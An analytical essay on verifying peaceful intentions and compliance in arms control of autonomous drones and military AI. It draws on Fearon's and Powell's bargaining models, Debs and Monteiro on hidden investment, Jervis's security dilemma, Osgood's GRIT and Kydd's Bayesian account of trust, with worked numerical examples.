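# Verifying the peaceful intentions of a former adversary in AI and robot arms control

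## What has to be verified

In arms control, states agree to limit the weapons they build, keep or use. The parties are often rivals or former enemies, so each wants a way to check whether the other is keeping its word. This checking is called verification. Governments have about half a century of experience verifying limits on nuclear missiles and bombers, but very little with weapons that run on artificial intelligence (AI).

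Suppose that two states, A and B, have fought a war and now promise each other not to attack and not to field autonomous attack drones, which pick out and strike targets without a person choosing them. Both keep the remotely piloted drones they flew during the war. They also keep civilian AI industries, whose cameras, chips and image-recognition software would work about as well in a weapon as in a delivery van. B's government would like to believe A, but what would it have to find out first?

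### Capability, conduct and intention

B may want to know A's capability, conduct and intention. A's capability is its stock of drones, missiles, factories, software and trained crews. Its conduct is what it does with them, such as where it bases the drones, how it exercises with them and whether it moves them towards the border. Its intention is what the people who control its forces plan to do, especially whether they would attack B if they saw a good chance.

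Inspectors can, in principle, observe capability and conduct. They can count the drones in a hangar or photograph a convoy by satellite, but they cannot observe a plan that exists only in the heads of a few ministers. Even a stolen war plan does not prove that a state intends to attack, since general staffs draw up plans for wars that nobody means to start. B therefore has to infer A's intention from other evidence, most of which has more than one plausible explanation. If A scraps half its drones, it may have given up on war, be short of money, or be making room for a better model.

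Reassurance is action meant to convince another party that one does not intend to attack it. It works best through a costly signal, an action that a peaceful state can take but a hostile one would find too expensive or risky to imitate. Scrapping obsolete drones is a poor signal to B because a hostile A would do it too.

Even if B knew exactly what A wants today, it could not be sure that A would stay peaceful. A's leaders may be sincere but lose an election, or the military balance may shift so that A expects few losses from an attack. Political scientists call it a commitment problem when others don't believe a promise, even a sincere one, because the promiser will later gain by breaking it.

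Arms control avoids some of this problem because B no longer has to judge whether A wants peace. B asks instead whether A has the means for a particular kind of attack, and whether B would notice if A began to acquire them. But a verified ban on one weapon does not verify the promise not to attack, since A could keep every clause of the drone ban and still invade with tanks and piloted drones. Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator of the 1987 treaty that banned all US and Soviet missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, made a related point even as he testified for it in January 1988. In a passage quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2007), he warned that better relations between East and West could not rest on arms control alone and also needed progress on human rights and regional conflicts.

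A state may also break a rule without meaning any harm, so a violation does not by itself prove hostile intent. In *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (2014), Edward Ifft, a former US arms control official, listed some innocent causes, including mistaken declarations, late reports, and field commanders who do not know the agreement's details. He distinguished these from a "material breach", the treaty-law term for a violation that affects the purpose of the agreement.

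### Monitoring, verification and Nitze's standard

Monitoring means collecting information about what the other party has and does. Verification means judging from that information whether the other party is keeping the agreement. Ifft places that judgement at the political level, though he then uses the two words interchangeably. United Nations bodies use a broader definition of verification, quoted by Matthew Mittelsteadt in *AI Verification* (2021), that includes collecting the information as well as judging it. The narrower definition is more helpful for A and B. For example, B's satellites may correctly show twelve drones at a base where A declared ten, but B's cabinet must still decide whether the extra two are a clerical error, are there for repair or are the start of a larger violation.

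Being able to observe an adversary is different from being able to catch it cheating, and confusing the two has had political consequences. *The Verification Issue*, a Cold War critique from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, accused supporters of arms control of making this mistake about the Soviet Union, among other errors. The paper is advocacy, and its account of Soviet violations should be read with caution, but the distinction holds regardless of the politics. AI adds a further confusion because computer scientists also use "verification" to mean checking that a program behaves as it should, and a drone's software could pass that check and still violate the treaty.

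States monitor one another in two main ways. National technical means are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, which it uses without entering the other's territory. In an on-site inspection, inspectors from the other party or an international body visit a place the agreement covers. Both methods work best with an agreed baseline, a declaration of what each side holds at the start, because without one nobody can tell what has changed. Under New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, each side could make up to ten inspections a year at sites with deployed weapons and eight at sites with non-deployed ones, and by early 2014 the parties had exchanged more than 3,000 notifications, as Ifft reports. Rivals can also agree on confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, notifications or data exchanges, which reduce fear of attack without limiting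 any weapon.

If A opens its hangars to inspectors, B learns that A is complying, but also where the hangars are and how thick their roofs are. Information sufficient to prove compliance may also help an enemy to attack, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off. States have tried to manage this in their rules on satellites. According to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, the parties to several arms treaties promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means or deliberately hide things from them, but kept the right to frustrate spying on matters outside the treaty. The line between legitimate monitoring and espionage is therefore a very sensitive question, most of all between states that distrust each other's intentions. For nuclear warheads, Ifft describes a partial remedy called an information barrier, a sealed device that measures an object, stores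 nothing and shows the inspector only a green or a red light.

No verification arrangement will ever be perfect. Ifft thinks it unreasonable to expect anyone to certify that no hidden illegal nuclear weapon exists anywhere in the world. He recalls how long it took to convince people that Iraq had no Scud missiles left, even though Scuds are large and the inspectors had unlimited access. Secret programmes have often come to light other than through inspections. A dissident group revealed Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment, and a deadly leak exposed Soviet anthrax production.

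Verification is usually judged by the standard of effective verification, which Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, put forward in the Cold War and Mittelsteadt adopts for AI. Under this standard, a state must be able to detect a militarily significant violation of the treaty's limits early enough to respond and deny the other side its benefit. The standard tolerates militarily minor violations, such as the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which plainly breached the 1972 treaty on missile defences but could do little to help shoot down American missiles. It is strict about timing, however, because how early a violation must be detected depends on how long a response takes.

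Suppose A would need 500 autonomous drones to overwhelm B's air defences, and B would need three months to strengthen them. B's monitoring could then miss twenty drones and still pass Nitze's test, but it must give three months' warning of the 500. If A could have all 500 ready in a week, the monitoring would fail even if it detected the preparations on the first day. Such a rapid move from compliance to a militarily useful violation is called breakout, and its speed matters to B as much as the resolution of its satellite images.

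Monitoring that falls short of the standard can still discourage cheating. Mittelsteadt counts this as a second goal of verification, since a government that cannot tell how likely it is to be caught may decide not to cheat. This helps B, but B would be unwise to stake its survival on A being deterred. Ifft argues that detection is not enough, and that the response to violations has probably been the weakest part of existing arrangements. He cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran as examples.

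### The difference between an autonomous and a piloted drone

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Official wordings vary. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes weapons that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. The main diplomatic talks take place in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), described a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. It added that a weapon still counts as autonomous if a person set the parameters of the target beforehand.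 "Operator" here means a human being, and Sari (2026), a legal scholar who compares the official definitions, points out that the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy also defines the word as a person.

*Target profiles* (Moyes, 2020) describes a process in which sensors collect data about the surroundings, an analysis of the data determines what to do, and the weapon applies force if the analysis meets certain conditions. An autonomous weapon carries out all these steps without human engagement, within some period and area. With a remotely piloted drone, a person intervenes partway through. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, in *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* ("Who decides to fire?"), describes an armed drone that flies itself to its destination while an operator watches the camera feed, chooses the target and orders the strike. AI may navigate, but the operator decides whether to attack. The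 person who launches an autonomous weapon may know what type of target it is set to attack, but not whom it will hit or when. The Turkish outlet Anews notes that such a weapon does not need AI.

Each of A's piloted drones has an airframe, a camera, a radio link, a warhead and a processor. In the permitted version, the software sends the picture to a pilot and waits for a command. In the forbidden version, the software compares the picture with a stored profile and issues the command itself. If the processor is powerful enough to do the comparing, the two versions may have identical hardware, and A could turn one into the other by loading a file. If the processor is too weak, A would have to change the hardware, and an inspector might notice. Missiles take time to build and occupy space, but a software change does not, so breakout from the drone ban could be nearly instantaneous for every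 suitable drone A already owns.

B would find it hard to see the difference from outside. Mittelsteadt observes that AI leaves no visible marker as it runs, which makes it difficult to tell whether a person or a program controls a given function, and that the code itself is hard to inspect for technical reasons. Watching the drone in combat may not resolve the question either, since Anews reports that public information does not always establish how far humans took part in individual attacks. Attestation, a cryptographic proof from hardware about which software it is running, might help.

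The choice of definition also affects what B must look for. On 4 September 2026 the chair of the expert group said that its final definition depends on the words "is capable of", and that the group had considered and declined proposals to define a weapon by its purpose or primary function, according to an unofficial United Nations transcript produced by speech-recognition software. If A and B borrowed this wording for their treaty, a piloted drone with a dormant autonomous mode would fall under the ban even if A's crews never switched the mode on. That suits B because a capability is at least present somewhere in the machine, whereas a purpose is a kind of intention.

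The gain is incomplete, however, because the chair also distinguished a specific group of targets that the attackers have chosen, such as a particular enemy formation, from a class of targets within which the weapon makes its own selection. Only a weapon that selects within a class is clearly covered. Whether the same drone on the same flight counts might therefore depend on what its crew decided before launch, and inspectors cannot see that in the hardware either.

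### Limits on weapons, on use and on development

A and B have agreed that neither may have a certain kind of drone. Limits on weapons are the easiest kind to verify, because inspectors can count objects once the parties have agreed how to define them. Even agreeing on definitions is laborious. The 1991 START I treaty on long-range nuclear arms had 124 definitions, and Ifft recalls that its negotiators had so much trouble defining "missile" that they had to split missiles into three classes and define each separately.

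A limit on use lets a state keep a weapon but restricts how it may use it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. Al Bayan reports that the ICRC also wants limits on the area in which such weapons operate and on how long they stay active. Limits on use may have humanitarian merit, but they do little to reassure B in peacetime. A can comply by not using the weapons until war begins, and B can check compliance only after that, from wreckage, recordings and witnesses.

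The diplomatic texts so far mostly address how weapons are used. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcribes the session of 3 September 2026, at which the chair dropped a disputed paragraph. Austria's delegate regretted the loss because the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things. The Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) confirmed that the 128 parties agreed on the remaining elements the next day. In a later session, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair listed these elements as a definition, the application of humanitarian law, human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. He mentioned no way for one state to check on another. The rules chiefly protect civilians, and a state can obey them whatever its enemy does. But if state A gives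 up its drones because state B gives up its own, A has to know whether B has done so.

A limit on AI development would apply earlier still, before any weapon exists. It might restrict which AI models a state's laboratories may train, or how much compute (the processing power, supplied by specialised chips, used to train and run models) they may use. Such a limit would appeal to B because it could delay a capability before anyone mounts it on a drone. It would be difficult to verify because AI models are dual-use, meaning that the same model can have both civilian and military, or both permitted and forbidden, applications. A model that recognises vehicles for a delivery firm may also be able to do so for a warhead. B would therefore have to monitor a large part of A's civilian economy, and A would have good commercial reasons to object even if it had nothing to hide.

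### What different kinds of evidence can contribute

Research on these questions comes from several disciplines, which address different questions. Game theorists treat A and B as players in a mathematical game and work out whether a promise would be believable, given what each knows and stands to gain. Their conclusions follow strictly from their assumptions, which real governments may not satisfy. Experimenters can test how people respond when one condition changes and the rest stay fixed, though the participants are seldom ministers and never face invasion. Statistical studies cover large numbers of real wars and treaties, but states choose which agreements to sign, so the treaties that exist may be the ones that were easiest to keep.

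Case histories can follow the disputes over a single agreement and, when archives open, sometimes show what leaders were thinking. They are the nearest thing to direct evidence about intentions, but they come decades late. Reports of autonomous weapons in use bear on the narrower question of how much an outsider can establish about who or what chose a target. Engineers can determine what an inspector with a given degree of access could detect, but not whether A would ever grant that access. That has to be judged from what governments have accepted and refused, though a government's stated reason for refusing may not be its real one.

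## Formal models of commitment between former enemies

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both would be better off if they agreed in advance on roughly the division a war would produce. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked what stops rational governments from reaching such agreements.

### The bargain that both sides should prefer

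Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 1, and A would win a war over it with probability p. The winner takes everything, and fighting costs the two sides cA and cB in the same units. A therefore expects p − cA from a war, and B expects 1 − p − cB. If a settlement gives A a share x and B the rest, A prefers it to war when x is more than p − cA, and B prefers it when x is less than p + cB. Because both costs are positive, p − cA is always less than p + cB, and both sides prefer any division with x between these two values to war.

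Fearon gives an example in which two players bargain over $100. Each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning, so the expected value of fighting is $30 for each player. Both therefore do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

The result requires that the two sides can divide the territory, or at least compensate each other for it. Fearon thought they usually can. Robert Powell (2006) pointed out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that A and B could award even an indivisible prize by lottery, with the same odds as a war but without the destruction. They don't because the loser might not respect the draw.

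Fearon found two main reasons why rational states might still fight. One is private information combined with a motive to lie about it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan could not correct the Russians because they had no reason to believe its boasts, and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan. Japan thus faced the same transparency-security trade-off, even though no treaty was involved.

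The other reason is a commitment problem, which is likely to matter more between former enemies. Powell cites Fearon's later work on civil wars, which found that after a few years of fighting both sides usually understand each other's capabilities, tactics and resolve. Yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, so ignorance alone can hardly explain why they continued.

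### The advantage of striking first

Fearon illustrates the first of his three commitment problems with two gunslingers. Each prefers living in peace to risking a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Repeated dealings don't help, because a gunslinger who has been killed cannot retaliate later.

Let f be A's probability of winning if A strikes first, and s its probability of winning if B does. A will leave B alone only if its share x is at least f − cA. B wins with probability 1 − s when it strikes first, so B will leave A alone only if x is no more than s + cB. A share that satisfies both exists only if

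f − s ≤ cA + cB.

In other words, the advantage of striking first must not exceed the two sides' combined costs of war.

Suppose each side's cost of war is 0.1. If f = 0.55 and s = 0.45, the advantage is 0.10 and the combined cost is 0.20. Any share for A between 0.45 and 0.55 will keep the peace. If f = 0.65 and s = 0.35, the advantage is 0.30, and A wants at least 0.55 but B will let it have no more than 0.45. An equal split would still be better for both than a war they started simultaneously with even odds, which would be worth 0.4 to each. But either could expect 0.55 from a surprise attack, so neither can trust the other to keep to the split.

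Fearon doubted that this extreme case explains many wars. European leaders apparently held extreme views about the value of striking first in July 1914, but he found no sign that they thought one side would attack regardless of what the diplomats agreed. Their countries had been at peace with the same weapons until then. He thought it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the range of workable bargains and so make other disputes more dangerous.

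Fear can also start a war that the condition alone would not. In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) describe a "Hobbesian trap" in which each side suspects that the other may be one of the few governments that would attack regardless. States that want only security, but would not suffer much from war, attack out of fear of these few. Their attacks would in turn give more reluctant states a reason to strike first. Costly signals may have some value here because knowing that A is peaceful would help B.

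### Shifts in power

A state may also attack because its rival is growing stronger. Baliga and Sjöström call a war preemptive if it is meant to forestall an immediate attack, and preventive if it is meant to stop an unfavourable shift in the balance of power.

In Powell's version of the preventive case, A and B divide benefits worth 1 every year. They value next year's benefits at a fraction δ of this year's. A war settles the matter for good, but destroys a fraction d of the benefits. A's probability of winning is p this year and p + Δ from next year on. If B attacks now, it can expect

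(1 − p)(1 − d) / (1 − δ).

If B waits, the best it can hope for is to receive everything this year and, from next year on, whatever remains after A has received enough not to fight. A could then get (p + Δ)(1 − d) a year by fighting, so waiting is worth at most

1 + δ[1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d)] / (1 − δ).

When both sides care a great deal about the future, δ is close to 1 and a single good year hardly counts. Attacking is then better for B if (1 − p)(1 − d) is greater than 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d), which simplifies to

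Δ(1 − d) > d.

B attacks, in short, if it would lose more from the shift in power than from the destruction of war.

Suppose A's chance of winning will rise from 30 to 70 per cent, a war would destroy 20 per cent of the benefits, and δ is 0.9, so the whole stream of benefits is worth 10. Attacking now is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6 to B. From next year A could get 0.56 a year by fighting, which would leave B at most 0.44. Even if B gets all of this year's benefits, waiting is worth no more than 1 + 0.9 × 4.4 = 4.96, so B attacks. If A's chance rose only to 50 per cent, waiting could be worth up to 6.4, and B would keep the peace.

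Both states in this example would do better than war if A could bind itself to give B 65 per cent of the benefits every year. B would get 6.5 instead of 5.6, and A would get 3.5 instead of the 2.4 it can expect from war. But once A is strong, it will not settle for 0.35 a year when it could get 0.56 by fighting, and B knows this. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, so B may fight even if it does not expect an attack.

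The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. Suppose A's chance of winning rose by the same 40 points, but in four yearly steps of ten. A could then leave everything to B during the four years before A reached full strength. Waiting would be worth about 6.3 to B, compared with 5.6 for attacking at the start, so the two could stay at peace.

Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared Russia's growing military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid a preventive attack, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon did not think this fear alone caused the war, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

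Powell showed that the first-strike problem works in much the same way. If B does not attack today, A can strike first tomorrow, and that opportunity alone shifts power towards A.

### Concessions that change future power

In Fearon's third case, the thing under dispute is a source of military strength. In 1939 Stalin wanted some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the stronger position the islands would give him to demand more, and their refusal led to a war that both sides wanted to avoid.

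Fearon later proved, as Powell reports, that such bargaining can avoid war if the two states trade a little territory at a time and each concession changes the balance of power only a little. The danger arises when a small transfer, such as a mountain pass, brings a sudden military advantage. In Powell's version of the model, war is certain only if the sudden gain in A's chance of winning is at least d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the benefits that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the benefits, this threshold is 25 percentage points.

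Disarmament raises the same problem, since a state that gives up weapons also gives up bargaining power. If B handed over all its drones at once, A might use its new strength to demand B's missiles too. Reductions in small, matched stages would be safer, but only if no single stage gives either state enough of an advantage to make new demands.

### Why knowing A's intentions is not enough

In all three of Fearon's commitment problems, the states understand each other's motives perfectly, those motives never change, and both sides would like to avoid the costs of war. B distrusts A because of what A will later be able to do or demand. Even if B's spies could read cabinet minutes showing that A's ministers sincerely wanted peace, B's calculations would not change, because the models already assume that B knows this.

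The models assume that A prefers a larger share to a smaller one. If A's government wanted nothing more from B, it would not use its growing strength to demand more, and B would have no reason to attack. But B would also need to be sure that every later government of A would want nothing more.

Better knowledge of an adversary can also make war more likely. Powell argues that Britain went to war in 1939 as it became more certain what kind of government it faced, because it was unwilling to satisfy Hitler's demands once it understood them. But Fearon accepted that uncertainty about motives could make any of the three commitment problems worse.

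### Hidden investment and the uses of verification

In the models above, A's power grows automatically, as it might through economic growth. In *Known Unknowns*, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014) instead let A choose whether to make a military investment that will strengthen it later. If B can see the investment and would go to war to stop it, A does not invest, because it would have to fight while still weak. If war would hurt B more than the shift in power would, B lets A go ahead, so neither case leads to war.

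Preventive war can therefore occur only when B is unsure whether A has invested. A may try to complete the investment in secret, and because B knows this, it may attack without conclusive evidence, sometimes when A has invested in nothing. Debs and Monteiro applied the argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

In this case, verification can ease a commitment problem. In the example above, suppose A now receives 0.3 a year, a stream worth 3 in total, and can raise its chance of winning from 30 to 70 per cent only through a secret drone programme. If the programme succeeds undetected, A can expect about 5.3. If B detects it in time and attacks, A gets 2.4. If B attacks only when it finds evidence of the programme, A would gain by cheating unless the chance of detection were above about 80 per cent. Good monitoring deters A from cheating and gives B less reason to attack A if it has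 kept its word.

Verification helps much less when the shift in power does not come from a hidden decision. B can measure the growth of A's population and economy exactly and still fear its consequences. B also knows without inspectors that it has given up a mountain pass, though they could confirm that each stage of an exchange has taken place before the next begins. If A can break out faster than B can respond, detecting the breakout does not give B enough time. And when striking first gives an advantage, precise knowledge of A's bases may increase the temptation to attack them. A verified limit on the weapons that make surprise attacks effective helps in that case because it reduces f − s.

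A verified limit could also weaken a separate motive for war that Powell describes, the cost of deterring an enemy forever. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". If A and B both hold fewer weapons and can verify this, each spends less to keep the peace.

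### Fast autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons could make the first-strike condition harder to meet in two ways. A swarm of drones that disabled B's air defences before anyone could react would increase the advantage of striking first. Weapons without crews would also reduce the cost of fighting. With f = 0.55 and s = 0.45, A and B could keep the peace if war cost each of them 0.1. If the cost fell to 0.04 each, the same ten-point advantage would prevent a stable settlement.

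Shorter warning times would add to the danger. Baliga and Sjöström note that when a quick response is crucial, each side watches for signs that the other has decided to strike, and has no time to clear up misunderstandings. A faulty warning system could then start a war.

But the defender can automate too, and interceptors that react within seconds might weaken a surprise attack, reducing f and raising s. In the example with a 30-point advantage, reducing the advantage to 20 points would be enough to make a settlement possible. Fearon also pointed out that "offensive advantage" can mean several different things. A weapon that mainly makes total victory and total defeat more likely, and stalemate less likely, may make cautious states less willing to fight.

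No one seems to have directly tested which effect would prevail. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the defence analyst Paul Scharre said he thought warfare with large swarms would probably come over the next several decades. Until then, the claim that autonomous weapons favour the attacker is plausible but unproven.

### A decisive lead in AI

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that expects sufficiently advanced AI to give its owner a "decisive strategic advantage" over everyone else, perhaps through cyberattacks that leave an enemy completely unable to retaliate. One adherent, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, thinks it plausible that a lead of only months could be decisive. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether the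 prospect of such a shift in power could tempt states into war, to secure the advantage or to deny it to a rival.

In Powell's model, a decisive lead is a large Δ that arrives quickly. His condition for war can also be written d < Δ/(1 + Δ). Since Δ cannot exceed 1, B has no reason to attack if war would destroy at least half of what is at stake. A nuclear war would surely destroy that much, so the fear of losing an AI race should not by itself drive one nuclear power to attack another.

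This comfort depends on a war being as destructive next year as it is now. If A's lead let it disable B's nuclear forces, A could later take everything with little damage to itself, and B could expect almost nothing from waiting. A patient B might then prefer even a ruinous war today. The argument for preventive war therefore depends on whether AI could remove an enemy's ability to retaliate, and on whether B believes that it could.

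Experts disagree about the first point. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) considers whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at most intellectual work, would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive capabilities. If it mainly spread those capabilities, no single state would gain the sudden advantage that the model requires.

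*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that policymakers without concrete evidence are likely to dismiss the danger as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely. This restraint would last only while they doubted the danger. The paper adds that governments might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's leading AI systems were evidently improving at an explosive rate.

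Slow diffusion is a better reason for calm. A state that leads in AI still has to turn its models into weapons, train units to use them and test whether they work. If this takes years, its power rises in steps, as in the four-year example, and B has time to strengthen its defences or copy the technology. This argument is persuasive for drones and other equipment that factories must build, but weaker for cyberattacks, where a better program might be usable almost at once.

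Proposals for managing the competition address different parts of the problem. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) explains "mutually assured AI malfunction", a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang under which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for unilateral dominance in AI. By Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, such a threat deters only bids that others can detect, and it could lead to attacks on projects that were never bids for dominance. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience, together with ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces. If these measures worked, they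 would reduce Δ, and B could tolerate A getting ahead.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds shared risks such as misuse and loss of control to a game-theoretic model of the AI race, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), however, competitors may deploy AGI early even when they expect a net loss from doing so, because the winner takes nearly everything and waiting has little value. Sharing enough of the prize would remove this incentive. Fearon saw a similar remedy in balance-of-power diplomacy, where a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals make compensating gains. But the winner of an AI race would have to share the prize after it had become the strongest, so a promise to share faces the same commitment problem it is meant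 to solve.

In the same model, verification slows the race during development but makes the breakout stage less stable. The preventive-war argument suggests one possible reason. Early in a project, a warning gives B time to protest, negotiate or catch up. But if inspectors report that A is a few weeks from success, B may conclude that this is its last chance to attack.

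## Formal models of reassurance

Fearon's and Powell's commitment problems arise even between states that understand each other's motives perfectly, which former enemies seldom do. Two former enemies may want only peace from each other, yet both may keep arming because neither can tell what the other wants. The models in this section start from that uncertainty and are used to study what a peaceful state could do to convince the other, and how much the other should conclude from it.

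### The security dilemma

Many of the measures that make one state safer make others less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is the standard treatment of this problem. One of its examples is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid Germany's coast, cut off its trade and isolate its colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy too, the British objected that it could only be an offensive weapon aimed at them.

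Jervis compared states to the hunters in a story by Rousseau. If they all stay at their posts, they catch a stag, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit, so none wants to cheat a reliable companion, but a hunter who suspects that another will run should run too. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does best by cheating a partner who cooperates. If they play only once, each should cheat whatever the other is likely to do.

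B doesn't know whether A is peaceful or hostile. If A is peaceful, it has the preferences of a player in a stag hunt and will reciprocate B's restraint, but if A is hostile, it has the preferences of a player in a prisoner's dilemma and will take advantage of that restraint.

Governments can also overlook the cooperative outcome in a stag hunt. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It described what would happen if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, but did not mention the possibility that neither would.

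Jervis argues that the fear of exploitation drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does before responding to an ambiguous sign of danger, while one that a surprise attack could destroy has to assume the danger is much greater.

### Osgood's unilateral concessions

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one side should start "an arms race in reverse". Under his plan, known as GRIT (graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction), one state would make a small concession on its own, without needing a treaty or negotiations, and invite the other to respond.

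Under Osgood's rules, reprinted in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a state should announce each step publicly before taking it, describe it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invite the other side to reciprocate in some form. It should keep taking such steps for a considerable time, even without an immediate response, but take larger risks only as the other side reciprocates. The steps should include military, scientific, economic and legal ones, and the opponent should not be able to predict which comes next.

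Under these rules, A might announce in March that it will withdraw one drone squadron from the border in April and invite B to make a gesture of its own choosing. If B responded, A could withdraw three squadrons next. If B did nothing, A could keep taking steps that B could not exploit, such as publishing its flight schedules or reopening a scientific exchange.

President Kennedy came close to trying this in June 1963, when he announced a halt to American nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Five days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ordered an end to strategic bomber production, and within ten days of the speech the two governments had agreed on a hotline. But Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later said that he had not heard of GRIT at the time and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. The thaw had stalled by the autumn. Neither side had given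 up any future options, so their gestures may have revealed little about their intentions.

Osgood's insistence on reciprocity also has a drawback. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* presents a model in which a state that reliably rewards cooperation gives hostile rivals a strong reason to cooperate temporarily. Their cooperation is welcome, but it is weaker evidence of good intentions. The other side may also mistake goodwill for weakness. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, points out that governments that seem too eager for arms control may lead an adversary to expect concessions in other disputes.

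### Trust as a probability

GRIT's rules don't specify how much B should infer from a particular concession. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) supplied a theory of such inferences. Its central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

In a later book, which Wheeler (2008) quotes, Kydd defined trust as the belief that the other side prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting one's cooperation. B's trust in A is then a probability. Wheeler, following the philosopher Martin Hollis, objects that this isn't trust, which requires people to forgo an advantage even when taking it would serve them. Kydd's definition still suits B, which needs a forecast of A's behaviour to decide whether to build weapons, though Wheeler's objection may be right about friendship.

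Suppose B gets 0 if both sides show restraint, −10 if B shows restraint and A exploits it, and −4 if B arms, whatever A does. Let t be the probability B assigns to A being peaceful, and assume that a peaceful A shows restraint while a hostile A exploits B's. B's expected payoff from restraint is then −10(1 − t), which is at least the −4 from arming only if t is at least 0.6.

Trust between A and B starts at 0.3. Restraint would be worth −7, so B arms, although it would prefer peace. A now scraps half its attack drones. B believes that a peaceful A would do this with probability 0.9, and a hostile A, hoping to catch B off guard, with probability 0.2. By Bayes' rule, B's trust rises to

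(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66.

Restraint is now worth about −3.4, which is better than −4, and B can stop arming.

Suppose instead that A can replace the scrapped drones by changing the software on its piloted ones. A hostile A loses little by scrapping them, and B puts the probability that it would do so at 0.8. The same concession now raises B's trust only to

0.27 / (0.27 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.27 / 0.83 ≈ 0.33,

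and B keeps arming. A has destroyed just as many drones as before and gained almost nothing by it.

### Choosing a concession

How much a concession changes B's belief depends on how much more likely a peaceful state is than a hostile one to make it. The price and number of the drones do not appear in these calculations. A peaceful state was 4.5 times as likely to make the concession in the original example, but only 1.125 times as likely after the software change. To raise B's estimate of the probability that A is peaceful from 0.3 to 0.6, the concession must be at least 3.5 times as likely to come from a peaceful A. If a peaceful A would make it with probability 0.9, the probability that a hostile A would make it can be no more than about 0.26.

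A should therefore give up something that a hostile state would need and could not quickly replace. For example, A could remove the powerful processors from all its drones, or scrap launchers that both piloted and autonomous drones need. Scrapping only the autonomous drones would not be enough if software can turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one.

Several small concessions can reassure B as much as one large one. Two would be enough if each were twice as likely to come from a peaceful state as from a hostile one, and if a hostile state that could imitate one would still find the other just as hard to imitate. With concessions as weak as the one in the software example, B would need eleven, and even that is optimistic, because a hostile A that can imitate the first can probably imitate the others.

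A refusal is also informative. If A had declined to scrap its drones in the original example, B's trust would have fallen from 0.3 to about 0.05. In the software example, it would have fallen only to about 0.18, because so many hostile states would have agreed.

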